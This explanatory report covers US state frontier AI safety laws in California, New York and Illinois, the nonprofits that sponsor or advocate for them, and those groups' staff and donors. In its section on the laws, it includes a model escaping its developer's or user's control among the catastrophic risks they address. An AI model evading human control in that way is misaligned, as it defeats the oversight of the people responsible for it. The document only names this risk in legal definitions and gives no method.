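# The advocacy groups behind state frontier AI safety bills in the United States

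## What is a frontier AI bill, and what does its sponsor do?

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that puts safety duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. By December 2026 three US states had such a law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

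A few small nonprofits have pushed for frontier AI bills in one state or another, mainly Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. In California they have formally acted as a bill's "sponsor", a term that New York and Illinois use differently.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes frontier models as the few general-purpose models so capable that they might do exceptional harm, such as killing many people or causing a billion dollars in damage. Turning that description into a legal test is hard because the test has to cover dangerous models without burdening fairly harmless ones.

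All three states use the same thresholds, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out. A frontier model is a foundation model (a large model with many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and has annual revenue above $500 million. In California, a company that trains such models but doesn't exceed the revenue threshold only has to provide a shorter report on each model.

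Computing power is useful as a measure because a developer can count it before anyone knows what the model can do, but it is only a proxy for capability and has quickly become less reliable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. The state laws have the same weakness, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold stays covered but owes new-model reports only for models above it. However, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

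These laws address "catastrophic risk". According to Davis Wright Tremaine, their shared definition is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that was already public does not count.

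### What the laws require

The central duty is to publish a safety framework, a document the developer writes to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. California fines large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), but it does not prescribe technical standards. The rule's strength therefore depends a good deal on what companies choose to promise, and a vague framework is hard to violate. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by barring the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

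Developers must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. They must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger.

California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law as having no whistleblower provisions.

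California caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fines alone are unlikely to deter developers. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual third-party audit of the developer's compliance, starting in 2028.

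### What a sponsor does in California

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member whose name is on it. California calls that person the author. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) cites the official glossary, which defines a sponsor as the legislator, individual or group who "developed a piece of legislation and advocates its passage".

Outside groups commonly sponsor bills in California. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, examined the state's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found an outside sponsor on 40% of the bills introduced and more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills did better even when Kroeger matched them with similar bills that had no sponsor. Sponsorship may not fully explain the difference, though, because groups may prefer to sponsor bills that already look likely to pass.

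A sponsor's work starts before there is a bill. *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (LeBov and Micheli, 2023), a guide for lobbyists, advises sponsors to research the problem, draft language, write a fact sheet and sound out committee staff, the Department of Finance and the governor's office. The sponsor then has to find a legislator to author the bill. The guide ranks this among the hardest decisions in the process and advises keeping a list of alternatives, because the first choice often falls through. Sometimes a legislator asks groups for ideas instead. In both cases, the Office of Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's own legal staff, writes the formal text.

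Negotiation often begins before the author introduces the bill and continues long after. The sponsor has to decide whether to open with a demanding version and trade parts of it away. LeBov and Micheli warn that this can backfire, because such a bill may attract opposition that even large amendments won't remove.

Meanwhile the sponsor gathers allies and gets them to write letters, and a single bill can draw dozens. CalMatters (2026) reported that groups send the letters through a portal on the Legislature's website, and that committee staff often rely on them when describing a bill's supporters and opponents. The letters are public records, but as of March 2026 the Legislature did not post them online, so anyone who wanted to read them had to ask staff for each bill's letters. Two Assembly members, one from each party, had introduced bills to change that.

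LeBov and Micheli put far more weight on meetings with members and staff before the committee hearing than on testimony at the hearing itself. A witness gets about two minutes, and most members have made up their minds by then. Only a handful of bills fail each year in votes of the full Senate or Assembly.

The governor can still veto the bill, so the sponsor talks to the relevant agency, the Department of Finance and the governor's legislative staff while it is moving through the legislature, partly to find out which amendments would make it acceptable. The sponsor checks in again just before the bill reaches the governor. After a veto, the sponsor can revise the bill and try again. Major bills often take several years, and frontier AI regulation in California took two attempts.

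People disagree about how much of this the sponsor controls. Critics say that sponsors are in charge and that legislators don't fully understand the bills they carry. Micheli rejects this, pointing out that the legislator's own staff write talking points, recruit supporters and deal with opponents. Yet less than six months earlier, LeBov and Micheli had told lobbyists that they would often be responsible for most of the work of getting a sponsored bill passed. Each description probably fits some bills. The public record seldom shows which one fits a particular bill, because neither house required legislators to disclose a sponsor or what the sponsor had written, as KQED reported in 2015. Legislators named sponsors voluntarily on a background form.

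### How SB 53's sponsors appear in the record

SB 53's sponsors were open about their role. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) is a bill analysis, which legislative staff write for members before a vote. Prepared for an April hearing, it names Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors in one sentence of its summary. It also quotes the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and a joint letter from a coalition that included all three groups. The bill was still modest at that point, with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and the committee had received no timely opposition.

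By September the bill also covered safety frameworks and incident reports, and it had gained opponents. The Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis lists the same three groups under "Source", the heading these documents use for a bill's sponsors. The three also appear first in the list of supporters, each labeled "co-source", followed by 45 others, including Common Sense Media, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the University of California. The eight listed opponents are all business or industry associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet.

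Staff then quote at length from a letter by the Secure AI Project and its allies, so the sponsor's case for the bill reached every senator in an official document. Such letters may not match a bill's current text. This one has companies reporting incidents to the attorney general, while the staff summary in the same document has them reporting to the Office of Emergency Services. The letter presumably described an earlier draft.

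### Outside groups in New York and Illinois

In New York, a bill's sponsor is a legislator. According to a citizens' guide from the New York State Senate, only legislators and their committees can introduce bills, apart from the governor's budget, but an interest group may have its own attorneys draft a bill. An outside group in Albany can therefore do most of what a California sponsor does, without the title or a line in the official analysis. Some traces remain in the "bill jacket", which the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* describes as a file on each signed or vetoed bill that includes the letters organisations sent to the governor's office about it.

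Those letters matter because a New York governor can get a bill changed after the Legislature has passed it. The governor signs the bill on condition that the Legislature later passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first, as Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) explains. Suppose legislators lower a limit on campaign gifts from $18,000 to $2,000 and the governor thinks that is too low. The governor signs the bill, and the following session the Legislature passes an amendment that sets the limit at $12,000. The original version is the law until the governor signs the amendment too.

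The governor, the leaders of both houses and the legislative sponsors usually negotiate these deals in private, and as far as Reinvent Albany knows, only a handshake binds them. Lobbyists on either side can try to influence the result, so a group that has spent a year getting a bill through both houses faces a second campaign. The RAISE Act went through this kind of negotiation.

Illinois also reserves the word "sponsor" for lawmakers. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *IL SB0315*, lists the Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen and the Republican senator Susan Rezin among SB 315's sponsors. At a hearing, committee members question "the sponsor and advocates", according to the ACLU of Illinois' *How to File a Witness Slip* (2026). Groups such as the Secure AI Project take part as advocates. Scott Wisor argued for SB 315 on that organisation's behalf in May 2026, according to NPR Illinois' *AI security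 debate emerges as "one of the most important issues" this session* (2026).

In Illinois, groups record their positions on a bill by filing a witness slip, an online form that any person or organisation can submit before a hearing. The ACLU of Illinois' *Illinois Witness Slip FAQ* explains that each hearing needs a new slip and that a group can take one position on a bill and another on an amendment to it. Anyone can look up the slips on the legislature's website, which makes Illinois more open than California about groups' positions.

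### Two kinds of nonprofit, and what lobbying reports disclose

Most advocacy groups in this field fall under one of two sections of the federal tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. Many charities choose a formula that lets them spend 20% of their first $500,000 a year on lobbying and smaller shares of anything above that, up to a total of $1 million. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby for its cause without limit and do some election work, but its donors can't deduct their gifts.

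Many groups run both a charity and a 501(c)(4). The charity takes foundation grants and tax-deductible gifts and pays for research and public education, while the 501(c)(4) does most of the lobbying. The two can share staff and offices if they keep separate accounts. For example, the Center for AI Safety is a charity, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is its lobbying arm. Neither a public charity nor a 501(c)(4) generally has to publish its donors' names, so outsiders often have to rely on donors' own disclosures to learn who funds a group.

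State lobbying reports give only partial information. An organisation that employs lobbyists in California files a quarterly report of its total lobbying payments and the bills it worked on. KQED pointed out that these filings do not describe the work. They also do not split the money by bill, so they can show that a group lobbied on SB 53 but not how much it spent on that bill. Every two months, New York lobbyists report their pay, their expenses and the bills they worked on. Illinois reports mainly cover lobbyists' spending on officials, such as meals and gifts.

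### Federal preemption and the main bills

Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress had twice failed to preempt state AI laws by March 2026, when the White House published a framework for a new attempt (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus*, 2026).

Each of the three state laws lets developers meet certain state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

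Frontier bills have come from both parties. In Michigan, Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced one in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). On 7 December 2026, Encode, now also known as Encode AI, and the Secure AI Project became sponsors of two more California bills. One is AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). The other is Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which state Attorney General Rob Bonta also sponsors (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*).

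| State | Year | Bill | Outside groups named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2024 | SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode (sponsors) | Vetoed |
| California | 2025 | SB 53 | Economic Security California Action, Encode, Secure AI Project (sponsors) | Signed September 2025 |
| New York | 2025 | RAISE Act | No formal outside sponsors | Signed December 2025, then amended |
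| Michigan | 2025 | HB 4668 | No formal outside sponsors | Not enacted |
| Illinois | 2026 | SB 315 | Secure AI Project (advocate) | Signed July 2026 |
| California | 2026 | AB 1, ASSURE Act | Encode, Secure AI Project (sponsors) | Introduced December 2026 |
| California | 2026 | Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Encode, Secure AI Project (sponsors, with the attorney general) | Introduced December 2026 |

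## Which organisations are behind the bills, and who works for them?

Of the four main groups, only Encode has sponsored all four of the California bills. People have moved among three of the groups, so they are not entirely separate. The fourth, Economic Security California Action, came to AI from campaigns about incomes and corporate power.

### Encode

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, aged 15. It was then a network of unpaid students called Encode Justice, and it still used that name when it sponsored SB 1047. In a May 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Revanur said that Encode had found it hard to turn the students' energy into results. She said it later decided to bring together people who already had something at stake in AI policy instead.

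The bills have an odd mixture of supporters. Revanur mentions family-first conservatives, mothers who lost children to addictive AI companions, and singers and actors who don't want anyone to clone their voices. Bereaved parents already care about AI, and legislators will probably agree to meet them, whereas a student network has to persuade its members to care and then keep them interested through exams. Revanur thinks many of these people would never have found one another without somebody coordinating them, and counts this coordination as part of what Encode and its allies contribute.

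However, the coalition that Revanur describes formed to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. It's less clear how many of its members worked to pass the frontier bills. SB 53 did have supporters from well outside AI safety, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, but signing a letter of support may take very little work.

Partners like these could also distract a small group from its own purpose. A parents' organisation, for example, may care a lot about chatbots but very little about bioweapons. Revanur told Qureshi that Encode keeps "very clear internal bright lines" so that it doesn't dilute its aims to suit everyone.

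Encode had three full-time employees when SB 53 became law, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Revanur wasn't one of them because she was still in college. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, became the best known of the staff after OpenAI served him with a subpoena at home in August 2025.

By August 2026 Encode listed ten people on its website. Revanur is president. Sunny Gandhi, who was vice president of political affairs a year earlier, is now co-executive director with Adam Billen. Calvin is still general counsel, and Brian McGrail is a second lawyer. The others are Seve Christian, who directs California policy; the policy advisers Claire Larkin, Ben Snyder and Jesse Rothman; and Holly Branco, who works in operations. Some of the ten may work part-time, so the two counts aren't exactly comparable, but the staff has probably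 more than doubled since SB 53.

Seven of the ten staff Encode lists work in Washington, D.C. Christian is in Sacramento, Revanur in San Francisco and Rothman in Boston. Encode lists nobody in New York or Illinois, although it says it helped pass both states' laws. Its staff must have done that work remotely, on visits or through local allies.

The Washington office makes more sense in light of what else Encode does. Encode lists eight recent wins, and only three are state frontier laws. Four more are federal:

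- the defeat of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws;
- the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes deepfake pornography a federal crime;
- a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that requires a human decision by the president for any nuclear launch;
- Senate report language directing DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to give priority to work on AI reliability, hardware security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

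Encode filed a court brief on OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure and helped lead a campaign to keep the company under nonprofit control.

A group's list of its own wins is weak evidence of influence, but Encode describes its role more specifically for some laws than for others. It says it "formally sponsored" SB 53, which the legislative record confirms, and "helped pass" the New York and Illinois laws. It also says its people appeared beside Governor Pritzker at the Illinois signing. The invitation suggests that the governor's office valued Encode's help, but doesn't show what that help was.

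Revanur acknowledges that the first laws do little directly, and told Qureshi that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily. She thinks the laws matter because they build up regulators in well-resourced states, which could then act quickly if the federal government doesn't. She also expects each law to make the next one easier, since governments are more comfortable following a precedent, and cites the audit requirement that Illinois added as an example.

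Revanur describes the larger aim as building political power for AI safety, and passing bills is one part of that. This helps explain why Encode's ten people work on so many projects. Her motto for very uncertain situations is "If you do everything, you will win." She admits that Encode often puts a lot of resources into things that don't work.

### The Secure AI Project

Nick Beckstead leads the Secure AI Project. In *About Me*, a personal web page last updated on 18 February 2025, he wrote that he had "recently founded" it. The group was a sponsor of SB 53 by April, so the bill must have been one of its first projects.

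Beckstead came to lobbying from philosophy and grantmaking. After earning a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University, Beckstead worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied threats to human survival, and in 2014 joined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to manage grants. Beckstead then became chief executive of the Future Fund, a grantmaker that depended on money from the crypto exchange FTX. After that came some consulting and a job as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. This background is rare in state politics. It would have given Beckstead many contacts among AI safety researchers and donors, but little practice at getting bills through a legislature.

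Thomas Woodside, the other co-founder, also came from the Center for AI Safety. Howie Lempel and Scott Wisor are policy directors, and Wisor argued publicly for SB 315 in Illinois.

The Secure AI Project seems to complement Encode, which says its own strength is assembling allies. The Secure AI Project is the first signatory listed on the detailed SB 53 letter that Senate staff quoted, although other groups also signed it and the public record doesn't show who drafted what. The two organisations have now sponsored three California bills together, which suggests that each finds the other useful.

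### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco. It is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, was founded in July 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. The IRS recognised the fund as a 501(c)(4) that September.

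Five months later Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the Action Fund sponsored. When the Senate passed the bill in May 2024, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, spoke for the group in Wiener's press release, according to the profile *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* on InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups.

Calvin was at Encode by the time of SB 53. Beckstead left CAIS to start the Secure AI Project within five months of the SB 1047 veto. Two of SB 53's three sponsors therefore had senior people who had come from CAIS or its lobbying arm, the Action Fund, which was no longer a sponsor. The order of events doesn't show whether the Action Fund lost interest in state bills because these people left, or they left because it was losing interest.

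Two of the three organisations sponsoring SB 53 drew on the same small circle of former colleagues, so the list of sponsors may not represent three separate judgments that the bill is a good idea. The overlap also meant that the sponsors started with people who had already been through a losing campaign in Sacramento. The groups are still separate organisations. Encode was four years old when SB 1047 was vetoed, and had sponsored that bill in its own right.

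CAIS Action Fund now works mainly on federal policy. It says its purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect the country from AI-related threats to national security. Its four listed priorities, which don't include state bills, are chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware, the prevention of malicious use, and American leadership in international cooperation on safe AI.

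CAIS Action Fund announced in *Joining the ASAP Coalition* that it supports an initiative by two senators, the Republican Mike Rounds and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, to make American science ten times faster by 2030. The initiative differs sharply from SB 1047, which the technology industry attacked as a brake on innovation. The group may have chosen its language partly for its audience, since an appeal to American leadership can win over members of Congress who would not support a bill they thought would slow AI down.

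As of November 2026, CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* page listed only its executive director, Varun Krovi. Krovi was previously a chief of staff in Congress and worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The Action Fund may have other employees it doesn't list, and it can share staff with CAIS.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has been growing. It announced in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) that Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's AI company, would become president. On the same day, it set up a Frontier Security Institute to connect AI developers with the military and intelligence agencies. Isaac Harris, a Navy veteran who advised the Secretary of Defense on Chinese technology, heads the institute. CAIS has since hired Phil Lau, a former Google executive, to run operations and Rochelle Nadhiri to head public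 engagement, but none of these four jobs is in state legislation.

Hendrycks has also fallen out publicly with Anthropic, one of the companies that the state laws cover. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in November 2026 he signed a statement denouncing the company for, among other things, lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Hendrycks added that numerous AI safety groups agreed in private but were afraid to sign because they might lose relationships or future funding. He didn't name them, so it is unclear whether they include any of the groups behind the state bills.

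### Economic Security California Action

Economic Security California Action belongs to a network that grew out of the Economic Security Project, a national organisation founded in 2016 to promote guaranteed income, meaning regular cash payments with no conditions. The project later also began working on the market power of large companies. Teri Olle directs its California work and has been the group's public voice on SB 53.

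The group is particularly interested in CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for startups and researchers. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the supply of the enormous computing power that advanced AI needs, so anyone else who wants to build AI has to rent from them. A public cluster would give people an alternative and weaken the three companies' hold on the market. The release compares CalCompute to a "public option", the American term for a government health plan that competes with private insurers.

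The other sponsors make a different argument for regulating AI. Encode worries about bioweapons and AI that escapes human control. Olle's statement on the signing mentions "widespread harm", but most of it is about who controls AI and who benefits, so someone who dismisses catastrophic risk as science fiction could still agree with nearly all of it.

The combination helped both sides. CalCompute let Senator Scott Wiener present SB 53 as helping small developers as well as regulating large ones, which made the bill harder to dismiss as hostile to innovation. CalCompute was also a large part of the bill until amendments in July 2025 added the transparency rules. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes those amendments.

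SB 53 sets up a group to plan the CalCompute cluster, but the state still has to find the money to build it, so the Economic Security Project was premature in telling its supporters that the law "creates CalCompute". Economic Security California Action isn't a named sponsor of either of the two December 2026 bills.

### The supporting groups

Several larger or better-known organisations have supported frontier bills or helped to defend state AI laws:

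- Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington under Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma.
- The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. It is also one of Encode's funders.
- The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for tighter rules on the largest technology companies, especially on competition.
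- Common Sense Media reviews films, games and apps for parents and lobbies on children's safety online.
- The Alliance for Secure AI concentrates on public opinion. Its chief executive is Brendan Steinhauser, a Texan who has run political campaigns and a communications firm, according to The Alliance for Secure AI's *Meet the Team*.

Frontier safety is a secondary issue for Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project, but their staff and reputations give a bill wider reach than the ten people at Encode could.

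### How many people do this work?

In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Moses (2026) expressed surprise that only "15 FTE" were working on AI safety in California state legislation. The figure began to circulate in November 2026. It counts full-time equivalents, so 30 people who each spend half their time on California would also count as 15.

Moses credits the number to Nikola Jurkovic, who had published a post on the same forum four days earlier, and doesn't explain how Jurkovic reached it or whom it includes. The two posts therefore provide only one estimate. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) argues more broadly that AI far beyond human ability could arrive around early 2028 unless someone slows development down. Jurkovic urges people without technical skills to take up one of three kinds of work, including lobbying California's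 government. A low headcount supports this attempt to recruit people, because it implies that each new person would make a noticeable difference, though the number could still be right.

Published staff lists allow a rough check of Jurkovic's figure of 15. Encode's ten people and the four named here from the Secure AI Project make 14, but most of them also work on Congress or other states, so the two groups together probably supply well under 14 full-time equivalents for California. To reach 15, Jurkovic would need to have counted people at other organisations. Moses suggests one candidate, Fathom, a nonprofit that works on trust and safety in AI. But Moses's list of active groups includes only Encode and Fathom, and omits the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53 the year before. Moses assumed the list was incomplete and asked readers for more names.

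The total also depends on who counts as working on AI safety. Moses excludes groups that focus on child safety and groups that only endorse bills. By that standard, Common Sense Media's lobbyists wouldn't count, and Economic Security California Action's might not either, even though it sponsored two of the four bills. A looser definition could easily double the total, but it would still be a few dozen people at most.

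## Who funds these organisations?

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, appears in the public record more often than any other donor. In three grant rounds between late 2023 and 2025, he awarded about $6.6 million to Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund. The network that Economic Security California Action belongs to received nothing in those rounds. Most of the other donors are publicly named without an amount, or not named at all.

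Nonprofits file a return called Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service every year. It gives their income, spending and highest salaries, but the public copy leaves out donors' names.

### Jaan Tallinn's grants

Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits outside evaluators to compare applicants. Each evaluator estimates how much good additional money would do at each organisation. Tallinn decides how much to trust each evaluator, software combines the estimates, and he can adjust the results. The method favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others are not (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

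Some applicants get an advance before the evaluators finish. If the advance is larger than the final recommendation, the group keeps the advance and gets nothing more. In 2025, the evaluators recommended $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which had already received an advance of $520,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The table uses the larger figure in such cases.

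| Recipient | Late 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $600,000 | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $893,000 | $1,146,000 | $433,911 |
| Encode | None listed | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Secure AI Project | Not yet founded | None listed | $520,000 |

All these grants were for general support, so Tallinn didn't tie them to a particular bill. The Action Fund's grant halved after the veto of SB 1047, while Encode's grew tenfold and the Secure AI Project received its first grant.

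A panel of three evaluators accounted for $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 grant in 2025. That panel was for applicants working on freedom. The round also had a three-person panel for applicants working on fairness and a main panel of six, which accounted for the remaining $12,000. The main panel may have been unimpressed, or it may have seen less need to give because the freedom panel was already giving so much.

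### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

The Action Fund's income rose from about $719,000 in 2023 to $3.58 million in 2024, the year it sponsored SB 1047. These figures come from a copy of its tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings. The group spent $2.39 million in 2024, including $570,000 on its own staff and about $1.7 million on outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors. It still had $1.76 million in reserve at the end of the year, after the veto.

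Tallinn was probably the Action Fund's largest donor at first. If the $600,000 from the late 2023 round all arrived that year, it made up 83% of the fund's income. The 2024 award equalled 46% of that year's donations, though some of it may have arrived in 2025. Siviq's copy of the return omits the names of the other donors.

The Center for AI Safety, a charity, had an income of $6.66 million in 2022, according to the nonprofit database Cause IQ. The database also lists a $5.16 million grant to the charity from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures gives mainly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Cause IQ added the grant to its records in July 2024 but doesn't show when it was paid. If the charity received it all in 2022, the grant made up more than three-quarters of that year's income.

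The Center for AI Safety's income had reached $10.2 million by 2024, and no single funder provided half or more of it, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Impala names the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust as major funders. Both host donor-advised funds, which are accounts that individuals put money into and then choose which charities receive it. The grants are made in the host's name, so the donor can stay anonymous.

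Tax law limits how much a charity can lobby, so a grant to the charity doesn't necessarily fund work on state bills. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, helped to build the organisation that set up the Action Fund, but its grant isn't evidence that Moskovitz paid for the campaign for SB 1047.

### Encode

Encode names seven institutional funders:

- the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund;
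- the Archewell Foundation, which Prince Harry and Meghan Markle set up;
- the Heising-Simons Foundation, a family foundation in California;
- the Future of Life Institute;
- America's Promise Alliance;
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund;
- the We Are Family Foundation.

At least three of the seven funders Encode names mainly support young people, which fits its origins as a student network. Only the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are known for their concern about AI catastrophe. Encode also mentions individual donors without naming them, and it gives no amounts or dates for any of its funding.

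Encode offers the seven names as examples, so the list may not be complete. It includes none of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies. Yet Revanur told Politico in 2023 that these were Encode's main source of money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). The newspaper, citing recent tax filings, also reported that grantmakers linked to Omidyar were still giving to Encode, but it didn't say how much.

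Encode is a 501(c)(4), according to Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, so it can lobby without limit. Tallinn's $516,000 is the largest gift to Encode with a published figure, but Encode must have other substantial donors, because ten salaries averaging $100,000 would alone cost $1 million a year.

Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and "executives at top AI companies". Excluding executives is unusual and useful, because they could otherwise donate personally when their company can't. But the rule doesn't mention investors in AI companies or the companies' ordinary employees, some of whom are now very wealthy.

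### The Secure AI Project

The Secure AI Project says it takes no money from corporations or foreign governments, but it doesn't publish its donors. It is a 501(c)(4) and raised $195,025 in 2024, according to Siviq's *Secure AI Project*. It spent nothing that year and didn't pay Beckstead, whom its tax return lists as a full-time chief executive.

We can learn almost nothing from that return about the group's work on SB 53, which began in 2025. Beckstead signed the return on 30 October 2025, a month after the governor signed the bill. Filing this late is normal and legal, but it means legislators usually vote on a bill long before anyone can look up what its sponsors raised or spent that year.

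Tallinn's $520,000 is therefore the best evidence of who pays for the Secure AI Project, and the group didn't disclose it. The fund did.

### Economic Security California Action

The national network's finances are public, but the totals don't separate its work on AI from its campaigns for guaranteed income, or California from the rest of the country. Economic Security Project Action, the lobbying arm, raised $4.6 million in 2024 and spent $3.6 million, according to Siviq. Its income had been about $2.5 million the year before. The charity, Economic Security Project, raised $14.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Inc*.

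InfluenceWatch's *Economic Security Project Action* describes the lobbying arm as a project of the Sixteen Thirty Fund and the charity as a project of the Hopewell Fund. Both funds provide a legal home for many left-of-centre campaigns. The conservative Capital Research Center runs InfluenceWatch. The description may be out of date, since the lobbying arm and the charity now file their own tax returns. Still, few would dispute that this sponsor is on the American left, given its campaigns for cash payments and against corporate monopolies.

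### Do a few donors stand behind all the groups?

Critics of the bills argue that a few rich people fund several of the organisations, which makes the movement look broader than it is. They usually point to donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Many of its members think that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways to do that, and Tallinn and Moskovitz are two of the biggest donors to work on preventing one.

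Encode and the Secure AI Project both received money from Tallinn in 2025, the year they sponsored SB 53, and they are now the only two outside groups sponsoring AB 1 in California. Their shared donor, like the former colleagues on their staffs, is a reason not to count them as two independent endorsements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $1.6 million in 2025 for the AI Policy Institute, which polls voters about AI, and $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. A legislator could hear from a sponsor, see a poll and read a news story that were all partly funded by Tallinn.

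However, sharing a donor doesn't mean that the donor controls the groups. Outside evaluators make many of the funding decisions, and the grants come without instructions about particular bills. Encode had already campaigned on AI for four years when it received its first $50,000 in the table, so Tallinn was backing an existing group. Organisations run by people who fear AI catastrophe also have few places to ask for money, so some overlap in their donors is to be expected.

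Donors can influence a group without giving orders, because a small organisation that needs its grant renewed next year has a reason to avoid positions its donor would dislike. Hendrycks claims that safety groups stayed silent about Anthropic for fear of losing funding. Among the sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53, Economic Security California Action is the best protection against this kind of pressure, since it has different donors and different priorities.

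The charge that the groups are fronts for the Left is weaker. The Washington Examiner made it in April 2026, when Encode and the Secure AI Project were promoting bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. For Encode, the newspaper cited Omidyar's money and staff who had worked for Democrats or left-leaning groups, including Revanur, a former intern for Representative Cori Bush. For the Secure AI Project, it cited Beckstead's seven years at Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz's large gifts to Democrats. This connects Moskovitz to the group through Beckstead's career, but the newspaper didn't identify any payment from Moskovitz to the group.

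Encode and the Secure AI Project both replied to the newspaper, but neither addressed its complaint, which was about their donors. Adam Billen of Encode said the group is nonpartisan and works with both parties. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said it was proud to support Republican and Democratic legislators, and that public support for AI guardrails probably explains much of elected officials' interest in it.

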